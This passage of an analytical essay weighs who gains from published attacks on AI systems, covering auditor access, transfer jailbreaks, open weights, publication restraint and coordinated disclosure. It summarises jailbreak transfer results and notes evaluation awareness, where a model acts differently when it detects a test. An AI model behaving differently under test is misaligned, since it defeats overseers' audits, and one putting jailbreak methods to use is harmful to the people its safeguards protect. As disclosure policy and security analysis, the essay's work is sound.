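White-box access can also give evidence that a failure is absent. An auditor who can only query a model can prove that a flaw exists by triggering it, but no finite number of harmless answers proves that there is none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. However many conversations with conservative and liberal users the auditor compares, he can't rule out flattery in the next one. If he can see the activations, he can check whether these internal numbers differ between the two kinds of user. If nothing in them separates the two, the model has no basis for treating the users differently. In practice, he can only report that his own tools found no difference, which is weaker evidence. Fine-tuning also helps by revealing whether the model still has a harmful ability that the developer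 trained it not to display.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what black-box access can do. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access and allows the same tests to be used on any model. It also argues that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since a minimum may not be enough. They differ mainly over whether the developer or the auditor should have to justify the level of access.

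The point about faithfulness has become harder to rely on. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested, as one reason outside tests of a finished model fall short. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can pass every black-box audit. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also argues that some recent incidents arose much earlier in development, so tests on the final version could not have caught them.

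### What evaluators could see in late 2026

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model in which the auditors had more than black-box access and limited documentation. Evaluators have since gained much deeper access, though seldom to the weights.

An early step was a pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning reveals more than the answer alone, but it is still text the model produces and does not provide access to gradients.

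Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reported that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, which include customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

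OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length, and two of the assessors published their own accounts. The access differs from one to the next:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). For the first stage they get selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints (snapshots that OpenAI saved during training), relevant training data, evaluation results and monitoring records.
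- Goodfire, a company that studies how networks compute their outputs, analyses the models' internals. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.
- METR can sample outputs from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can read transcripts and monitoring records from that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, a large number of past transcripts and safety documentation.

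Of these four, only Goodfire clearly has white-box access. The others get many more outputs than a customer would, from more stages of training, and much outside-the-box information. That may well be more useful than gradients for judging whether a company handles risk competently, but it does not let them run published gradient attacks. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

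Outside evaluators face tighter restrictions on what they publish than on what they examine. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, reported its main conclusions freely but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

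These arrangements let an outsider study a system's weaknesses closely without publishing all the details. The public gets a conclusion and a note about what was withheld. Readers have to trust the evaluator because they cannot check the evidence themselves.

### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker without access to the target's internals can use those of a similar model instead. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* measures how well this works on agents trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. With full access to the target, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 often cut the agent's score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, so saving the altered picture in the usual format would erase the attack, and the attacker would have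 to alter the pixel values inside the program.

The researchers then reduced the attacker's access in two stages. In the first, the attacker knew the game, the training algorithm and the network's architecture, but not the weights, so he trained his own policy in the same way and used it to design the attack. In the second, he did not know the algorithm either, and used a policy trained with a different one. The attack grew weaker at each stage, but even the least informed attacker could significantly reduce the scores in most games, especially with larger changes. When the attack altered a few pixels by a lot instead of all of them by a little, not knowing the algorithm barely weakened it in most cases.

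This weakens arguments that rely on secret weights, but the attackers in these tests had a large advantage because they could train in the same game as the target. Anyone can run Pong at home, but few people outside a car company have its simulator or road recordings. Secret weights therefore protect a system poorly when outsiders can reproduce the training task, and probably better when they can't.

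For language models, the evidence has become more mixed over time. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading closed models, had come from white-box attacks on open models. The best-known example is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou, Wang and colleagues used the gradients of small open-weight chatbots to build jailbreaks, then tried them on closed models. The jailbreaks worked on roughly half of the test requests with GPT-4 but only about 2% with Claude 2, so Claude 2 is a poor example of success. The small chatbots were trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers suggested might explain why the attack worked better on OpenAI's models.

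Later researchers often failed to get such attacks to transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested such jailbreaks on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 models that accept images. An image altered using one model's gradients reliably jailbroke that model but almost never jailbroke another, unless the two were closely related.

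Whether an attack built on a substitute model transfers to a closed model seems to depend on how alike the two are. An attacker who knows little about the closed model cannot tell in advance whether his substitute is close enough, which gives the developer an advantage. That advantage is limited, because the attacker can try many substitutes and attacks and needs only one to work.

### Open weights

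If the developer publishes the weights, attackers don't need a substitute model, because they can run every white-box method on the model itself. The developer keeps some advantages, such as knowing the training data and having time to test before release.

However, a white-box attack paper may add little to what someone can already do with their own copy of an open model. Casper and colleagues cite several findings that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. Someone who wants their copy to produce harmful output can therefore retrain it instead of looking for an adversarial input.

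Adversarial inputs matter when someone else is running the model. Suppose a shop builds a customer-service assistant on an open model. A fraudster cannot retrain the shop's assistant, but he can download the same weights, use a published method to build an attack, and type the result into the shop's website. The shop also has white-box access and could have found the weakness first, but it may employ nobody who knows how to look. When both sides have the same access, the advantage goes to whichever has more skill and patience. Skill may count for less if AI agents can devise attacks.

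Open models also weaken the protection that closed models get from keeping their weights secret. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed models, so an attacker doesn't have to wait long for a substitute of roughly similar ability. Similar ability doesn't guarantee similar weaknesses, as the failures of attacks to transfer show, but each new open model gives attackers another substitute to try.

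### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also try to reconstruct the target's internals from its answers. Judging by Tramèr and colleagues' tests, copying a large network exactly would take too many queries, but most attackers don't need an exact copy. They can train a rough imitation on the target's answers, attack that, and rely on the attack transferring to the target. The Atari experiments suggest this should help, since attacks transferred better from policies that more closely resembled the target. Casper and colleagues propose, as future work, attacks that use a model of the target learned from black-box access. If such attacks worked well, an outsider could get part of the benefit of white-box access, and the white-box method would favour developers less. A developer can make imitation slower and more expensive by limiting queries, but can't rule it out while it still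 has customers.

Access meant for auditors can leak in the same way. Casper and colleagues warn that someone can sometimes reconstruct a model's weights even when they are withheld. A network multiplies activations by weights, so an auditor who sees an activation of 0.4 and the resulting product of 0.2 knows that the weight is 0.5. But showing an auditor a small share of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk. The risk depends on whether the auditor could rebuild the model from everything he sees.

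### Physical possession

A car, phone or security camera may contain the model that runs it. Anyone who buys the product then has a copy of the model, even if the manufacturer has tried to block access to it.

Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security research team, demonstrated the problem in 2019 in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The team gained control of the Autopilot computer in a Tesla Model S and studied its software. They then used images to trigger the automatic wipers and small stickers on the road to mislead the lane-keeping system.

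Tencent's researchers describe breaking into the car's computer and reverse-engineering it. Casper and colleagues instead say that the attack was easy because software licences legally required Tesla to open-source Autopilot. But the code that Tesla released in 2018 to comply with licences covered components such as the operating-system kernel, not the networks that interpret the road. The difference matters because a manufacturer that avoided such licences by choosing other software would still have to hand over the driving computer with every self-driving car it sold.

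Tesla replied that it had already fixed the flaw that let the researchers in. Such an update makes the next break-in harder, but weights that somebody has already copied stay useful until the manufacturer replaces the model with one different enough that old attacks fail.

### Where developers can keep the internals private

Casper and colleagues anticipate the objection that white-box methods could reach attackers, and answer that developers can typically take measures to keep white-box access from malicious people. The 2024 paper on audits suggests measures that would still let auditors in. Auditors could use an interface to run white-box tools on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave. They could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. Or they could work on site in a secure room, as the International Atomic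 Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditing offers legal models, including confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest.

Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable with existing practice. Auditors might pose less risk than staff in one respect, since AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers, who take what they know with them. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

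The argument that attackers lack the weights is convincing for closed models that run only on the developer's servers. Even then, attackers may be able to develop attacks on a different model, or on an imitation of the closed one, and transfer them. The argument fails for open-weight models because their weights are public. For products in customers' hands, it holds only while the weights stay protected, and one successful break-in is enough if whoever extracts the weights shares them.

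The balance between defenders and attackers can also change over time. The developer of a closed model may later release its weights, or someone may steal them, and any published attack will still be available. A white-box attack that only the developer can use this year may be usable in three years by anyone who downloads the model. By then the model may be obsolete, or it may be running in thousands of small products that nobody maintains.

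| How people get the system | Who has the internals | Whom a published white-box method helps |
|---|---|---|
| Closed: runs on the developer's servers | The developer, and any evaluators it admits to the weights, gradients or activations | Mainly the developer and those evaluators. Attackers gain if they have a similar enough model for the attack to transfer. |
| Open weights: anyone can download it | Everyone | Both sides. The developer can use the method before release. Attackers gain most against products that other people have built on the model. |
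| Physically distributed: inside a car, phone or camera | The developer, and anyone who breaks into a copy | The developer, until someone extracts the model. After that, attackers gain too, and the developer's advantage depends on how quickly it can replace the model in products already sold. |

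## The case for restraint: publication helps attackers when no fix exists

Publishing an attack gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge. Attackers can use it at once, but defenders can act on it only if a fix exists, and they then have to find and install it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, started from this difference to work out when publishing research makes misuse more or less likely. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with harmful uses would be bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases". They deliberately left out the effects of publication on science, the economy and public accountability, so a paper that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

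### The text generators of 2019

A dispute over GPT-2, a language model that writes text, prompted their paper. OpenAI announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 but did not release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the consequences. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

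Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, argued for releasing such models. They built Grover, a model of the same size that writes fake news articles on request, and found that it was also the best tool for detecting its own articles. In a test with equal numbers of human and Grover articles, a detector built from Grover was right 92% of the time, against 73% for the best detector built from another model. The team published the code and the smaller versions, and gave the largest to research groups that applied. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers argued that the articles were not yet good enough to do much damage and that researchers need strong generators to study defences. He added that a serious adversary could easily train something larger, since Grover had cost only $35,000.

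Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed arguments from computer security, including the idea of "responsible disclosure" and the critics' claims that attackers would build their own model anyway and that secrecy offers poor protection. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published it, and one of them complained that OpenAI had delayed release for several months, when about a month is common for software flaws. But delaying disclosure of a software flaw gives the maker time to write a patch, and no patch can stop readers from believing fake news.

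### What decides who benefits

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication does little harm if attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, either by discovering it themselves or from one another. The same reasoning applies to defenders, since warning Facebook about a weakness achieves little if its own researchers have already found it. Shevlane and Dafoe think large technology companies are often the most likely to make such discoveries. A shop that runs a customer-service assistant on an open model is less likely to make them.

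For publication to help attackers, they must also be able to apply what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or further expertise. Defensive research can help attackers too, because someone who knows how a detector works can look for ways to evade it.

Publication helps defenders most when it gets more people to look for a fix. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in surveys. A broad survey from 2018 cited 40 attack papers and 22 defence papers, while a survey of provable robustness cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, so the counts depend heavily on a survey's subject. They are weak evidence, but they give no reason to assume that every published attack will prompt many people to look for a fix.

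The search for a fix may also fail. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of the basic design. Defenders can sometimes manage without a fix by detecting the attack, which was the hope for Grover. Suppose that one article in a hundred is machine-written, and that a detector classifies 92% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 92 of the 100 generated ones and wrongly flag 792 of the 9,900 human ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be mistakes.

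The 92% figure also came from a detector as large as the generator. Against the largest generator, the mid-sized Grover detector was right 81% of the time and the smallest 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Zellers and colleagues call Grover an effective detector even when the generator is much larger, which is a generous reading of these results. The results do show that defenders need strong generators, but they also suggest that an attacker with a bigger model will often get past the detectors that everyone else has. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, judged that too low to rely on alone, and conceded that releasing the detector would help people evade it.

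Finally, a fix has to reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change the code once and protect every visitor, but a fix that each user must install, or that requires new hardware, spreads slowly and may never reach some users.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to attackers of moderate ability, because the least capable cannot use a paper and the most capable would have found the result themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

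The range of skill levels at which people benefit from publication depends on what researchers release. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps almost everyone less skilled who can apply it. If the release includes a program that anyone can run, the range extends down to people with hardly any skill. A paper can widen the range at both ends if it presents a new method together with a ready-made attack.

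In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, uses "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He sets out a finer scale of eight grades of availability, from a bare idea to a ready-made product, and argues that each step reduces the skill an attacker needs. In 2019, the makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, stopped partway along this scale by publishing an outline of the algorithm but not the program, to protect online poker. Withholding the program keeps out casual cheats, at least for a while, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper without code often prompts other people to write the code.

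A general idea can also be dangerous without the details. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. He also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to a promising method that is already public. This helps adversaries because there are many possible ways to do harm, and a list of the best ones saves them the search.

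Attention hazards weaken the common defence that published attacks are already public. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on language and vision models, partly relies on this defence, arguing that adversaries willing to read several dozen papers could find the work themselves. But the survey helps attackers who would not have read those papers. It also argues that a clear overview helps defenders more than attackers, which is a better argument because defenders are short of time too. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

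### "Someone else would publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument among researchers that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. When estimating whether attackers would get the result anyway, they count discovery by attackers but not publication by other researchers. They say a researcher should ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

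Suppose five teams have each found the same attack on a widely used model, and no fix exists. Each team expects the other four to publish, so it reasons that its own silence would change nothing. All five publish, and attackers get a method they would not have got from these teams if all had held back. Each team reasoned correctly, but the result may be one that none of them wanted.

This is a strong argument for a shared rule but a weaker one for a single team acting without one, since one defector among the five is enough to release the attack. Hagendorff offers two more replies. First, people imitate each other's conduct, good and bad, so a team that holds back makes others more likely to do the same. Second, nobody can be sure that a rival will make the discovery, only that one might.

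GPT-2 provides a little evidence for both sides. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model before OpenAI released it, so the capability spread within months, as the critics had predicted. But Hagendorff would have predicted that some of those groups would choose to release their models in stages, and they did.

### Software, master keys and viruses

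Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields to explain why the disclosure practices of software security may not suit other fields. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to most users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw unaided, since finding a bug is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. All of this favours publishing, at least once the maker has had time to prepare the patch.

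Mechanical locks are harder to repair. In 2003 the computer-security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. He wrote that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed, short of giving up master keys. Owners would have had to replace locks by hand, one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but researchers in his field normally publish flaws.

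Some viruses may have no remedy. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and a paper that explained how to make a virus as hard to vaccinate against would help attackers while giving defenders little to work on. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against a bomb.

Biologists have drawn practical rules from such cases. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend disclosing information in whichever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* covers flaws in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, a close parallel to attacks on a learned filter. It advises anyone who finds such a flaw to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard when reporting it. Showing that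 a dangerous sequence would pass the screening software does not require making anything from that sequence.

Coordinated disclosure normally delays publication until a patch is ready, but some knowledge may have no patch, so the delay could last indefinitely. Hagendorff, writing about machine learning, argues that researchers must then refrain from doing or publishing certain work. His conclusion is milder and would limit only how researchers share their findings, not which legitimate questions they study. The milder version makes more sense for attacks on learned systems, because a ban on studying a weakness would also stop anyone from looking for a fix.

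### From misuse of AI to attacks on AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about people who misuse AI rather than people who attack it. They expect defences against misuse to be especially difficult because AI can imitate people, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits rather than code. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by faking a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody owns and few people would want to give up.

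An attack on a classifier is more like an attack on software, because the classifier has an owner who could fix it. If a closed model such as a spam filter has a weakness that can be fixed, the company can retrain it and install the new version on its own servers without asking users to do anything.

But a classifier's flaw may not be fixable. A programmer can fix a missing password check by adding it. Retraining the thousand-pixel classifier may defeat a published list of signs, but not the method used to produce it. As long as the new weights are about the same size, an attacker who gets them can shift the score as far as before. Publishing the list is therefore rather like publishing an ordinary software flaw, while publishing the method is closer to Blaze's publication on master keys.

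When there is no complete fix, secrecy about the system can provide some protection. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks that transfer from a substitute image classifier to the real target. Attackers could do better when they knew whether the target had a defence and chose a substitute to match. Revealing that a model was defended therefore helped attackers, even without details of the defence. This evidence bears on what owners should reveal about their systems, and only indirectly on what outsiders should publish.

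### An illustrative model

A small model can show how these factors combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let L be the loss if attackers exploit a flaw before its owner fixes it. If researchers keep the flaw secret, r is the chance that attackers find it and g the chance that the owner fixes it first. If researchers publish, u is the chance that attackers use the attack and f the chance that the owner fixes the flaw first. The expected losses are

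secrecy: r(1 − g)L

publication: u(1 − f)L

Suppose r = 0.3, g = 0.1 and u = 0.9. Secrecy then costs 0.3 × 0.9 × L = 0.27L. If the flaw is easy to fix, so that f = 0.8, publication costs 0.9 × 0.2 × L = 0.18L and is the better choice. If it is hard to fix and f = 0.2, publication costs 0.9 × 0.8 × L = 0.72L, nearly three times as much as secrecy. The two are equal at f = 0.7. In general, publication is better when

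f > 1 − r(1 − g)/u

With g and u as before, the chance of a timely fix needed to justify publication depends on r as follows:

| Chance that attackers find the flaw unaided (r) | Publication is better if f is above |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |

The case for restraint is therefore strong when attackers are unlikely to find the flaw and the owner is unlikely to fix it in time. If attackers are almost certain to find it anyway, even a small chance of a fix justifies publication. The gap between r and u roughly corresponds to the Goldilocks zone, the attackers who could use the result but not find it themselves.

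Researchers can narrow that gap by withholding code. If this cut u from 0.9 to 0.5, publication would be better whenever f was above 0.46, instead of 0.7. But the owner might need the code to develop a repair, in which case withholding it would lower f too.

The model makes publication look worse than it is because it omits two benefits. The first is the lasting benefit to later systems. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on image defences were useful mainly to people who had not yet designed their own defences, and a model of one flaw in one system does not include that benefit. The second is that users may read the warning and stop relying on the system, which would reduce L.

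Other omissions make publication look better. The model uses the same L in both cases, although publishing a flaw might raise the number of attackers from one to hundreds. It also leaves out later attacks that build on the published one, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge the whole line of work. For example, one objection to withholding GPT-2 was that its text was too hard to steer to be useful to propagandists. Within months, Grover, which writes an article to match a given headline, had begun to remove that obstacle.

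### What restraint costs

Restraint requires someone to decide who may see the work. Zellers's team checked every researcher who applied for the largest Grover model and approved more than 30 groups. Zellers called the process slow and admitted that the team had made up the rules on its own. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well chatbots' safeguards hold up over long conversations, withholds the exact prompts that worked, and researchers must still apply to the author for them.

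Larger institutions could do this more fairly, but they bring other problems. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations too much control over AI. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people gain status and power from access to secrets. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for reporting unflattering results. Whittlestone and Ovadya also think well-designed institutions could stop laboratories from citing misuse as an excuse to keep results to themselves.

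Secrecy also slows outside checking, and the claim that no fix exists is sometimes the one that most needs checking. In 2013 researchers reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise a new botulinum toxin, and they withheld its genetic sequence for that reason. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* recounts that a second study found the antitoxins could neutralise it, although 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise reference toxins. The reason for secrecy was therefore partly mistaken, and withholding the sequence made it harder for other laboratories to discover the mistake.

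Restraint achieves least against attackers who are already ahead of published research. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some states may employ people who can do the research themselves, but they argue for considering all wrongdoers, not just the most capable. The strength of this argument depends on who would do the damage. If one intelligence agency would cause most of it, keeping the method from a thousand amateurs would prevent little harm.

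It also matters whether attackers know about a flaw or could merely discover it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) defends publishing its attacks partly on the grounds that the weaknesses "likely exist regardless of our work". They surely do, but r is the chance that attackers find a weakness, and a weakness may go unnoticed for years.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This result fit both the critics' view that the danger had been slight and the supporters' view that the delay had worked. Hagendorff doubts that the monitoring could show which side was right, because it mainly covered online communities and would have missed private plans or well-resourced groups.

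Restraint can also fail by accident. Stability AI began the 2022 release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering access only through hosted servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Still, publishing an attack too early is harder to correct than withholding it too long, because publication cannot be undone. When nobody yet knows whether a fix exists, this is a good reason to wait while someone looks for one, though not indefinitely.

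## The case for telling those who can fix it first

A researcher who holds back an attack in the hope of a fix has to decide who should look for one and how long to wait. Coordinated disclosure settles both questions in advance. The researcher tells the people who can fix the flaw, gives them an agreed time to do it, and then publishes. Supporters agree with advocates of immediate publication that the public should learn about weaknesses, and with advocates of restraint that attackers read papers. They want defenders to learn about a flaw first, but they expect the secrecy to end.

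### How it works for ordinary software

Much of the practice comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws from researchers to companies since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. In a simple case it has five steps:

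1. The researcher privately reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the product.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks it.
3. Both sides keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called the embargo.
4. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to users.
5. The researcher, the vendor or both publish an account of the flaw, so that users know why they need the fix.

Vendors don't always answer when a researcher reports a flaw. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, some researchers then publish after giving the vendor notice, and others ask CERT/CC to step in. CERT/CC checks the report and may turn it down because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts, it tries to reach the vendor and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt, so a vendor can't delay publication by not replying.

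Other organisations allow more time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised a 90-day limit in 2014. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days, but only 7 if the firm finds that attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC may also publish early in that case, because attackers already know about the flaw and secrecy mainly keeps users from learning about it.

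The deadline exists because vendors can otherwise wait indefinitely. According to the online guide *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, some left reported flaws unfixed for years before Project Zero began enforcing its limit. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. Exceptions include unusually serious threats and flaws that nobody can fix without changing an established standard. When CERT/CC announced the 45-day rule, Government Technology reported that it would continue to withhold exploits, the code or programs that show how to use a flaw.

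### A flaw with no single owner

In March 2020 CERT/CC published a general warning about neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. An attacker who can influence what such a network classifies can make it give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. CERT/CC's examples include speech recognition that writes down words the attacker picked, and the road stickers that misled a Tesla. The attacks it knew of took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

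Most of CERT/CC's warnings concern particular products, but this one concerns a training method used in a great many, so CERT/CC had no obvious vendor to tell and told none. It knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks much harder but not impossible, and ordinary safeguards around the model. It also listed public libraries of attack code that owners could use to test their own systems. An embargo would have been pointless, because researchers had been publishing papers on the weakness for years.

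CERT/CC overstated the danger when it wrote that an adversary who can interact with a machine-learning system can always fool it. Athalye and colleagues' attacks fooled one adversarially trained classifier only about half the time when they stayed within the limits its designers had set. But CERT/CC was right that nobody had a general fix.

Three of the people who wrote the warning later examined how such flaws would fit into the usual system for managing vulnerabilities. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) starts from the CVE list, a catalogue that numbers publicly known software flaws. When US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, officials usually take "known" to mean those with CVE numbers, and many companies' scanning tools work from the same list. The 2020 warning has no CVE number, so these routines would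 miss it.

A number alone would not have helped much, because a company would still have to find out which of its products contain a network trained this way, and vendors seldom disclose that. The flaw is also hard to score. Spring and colleagues tried the standard severity scale, which is based on a reasonable worst case, and got the maximum of 10.0 because somebody might use the algorithm to steer a car. They suspected the scale was at fault. The published warning has a score of 0, with every component left blank.

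When the flaw is in a shared method, there is no particular person or company to tell first, so coordinated disclosure amounts to little more than a public warning. An attack on one company's face-recognition gate can be reported to that company first, even if it exploits the same general weakness, because the company can still change the gate.

### Many developers and no patch

Between these extremes are weaknesses that several developers share. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) took the 40 strongest jailbreak attacks they had built on one open-weight model and tried them, unchanged, on closed models. The attacks worked 70% to 90% of the time on three models from OpenAI and Google, and 15% to 18% on two from Anthropic. A researcher with such a result has three developers to tell, and they may need very different amounts of time to fix the weakness.

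Suppose nine vendors share a flaw, and each has a 90% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all nine finish in time is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

Even if vendors act promptly, the embargo will probably end before everyone is ready. An early fix can also reveal the flaw, since attackers may work it out from the change. VulnCheck treats any published patch as public disclosure for its own purposes.

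It can also be hard to know whom to tell when a product is built on another company's model. If a shop's customer-service assistant fails, the fault may lie in the shop's software or in the underlying model, and the researcher may not know whose model it is. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that companies selling such applications either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which model they use.

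Even a developer who gets the report may be unable to patch the flaw. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out that the flaw may be spread throughout the model, or that retraining may cost too much. Their example is LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions used to train image generators. After researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, its makers took it offline, but this did not change models already trained on it. Each developer had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk.

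A private warning can still be worthwhile in such cases. Security staff distinguish a fix, which removes a flaw, from a mitigation, which makes it less harmful. Spring and colleagues mention the common advice to keep certain file-sharing services on a trusted local network and off the internet. The shop could similarly stop its assistant from issuing refunds until the developer has a better solution. That takes an afternoon and may protect customers better than a hurried retraining.

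Retraining can also hide a flaw without removing it. If a researcher sends a developer ten jailbreaks, the developer can train the model to refuse all ten and truthfully report that none of them works any more. An eleventh, made by the same method, may still work. To guard against this, the researcher can report the method with six of the examples and keep four to test the repair. If the four still work, the developer has trained the model to refuse the reported examples without fixing the flaw.

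For models with open weights, Lent and colleagues recommend a best effort at disclosure, such as writing to the developer or posting a notice on the site that hosts the model. This can improve the next version, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

### Releasing some of the details

A researcher can still withhold some material when the embargo ends. In graded release, different audiences get different levels of detail, from aggregate results, through the method and the code, to working attacks. The public might get the aggregate results, vetted researchers the code, and only the affected developers the attacks that worked. Recent papers differ in how much they make public.

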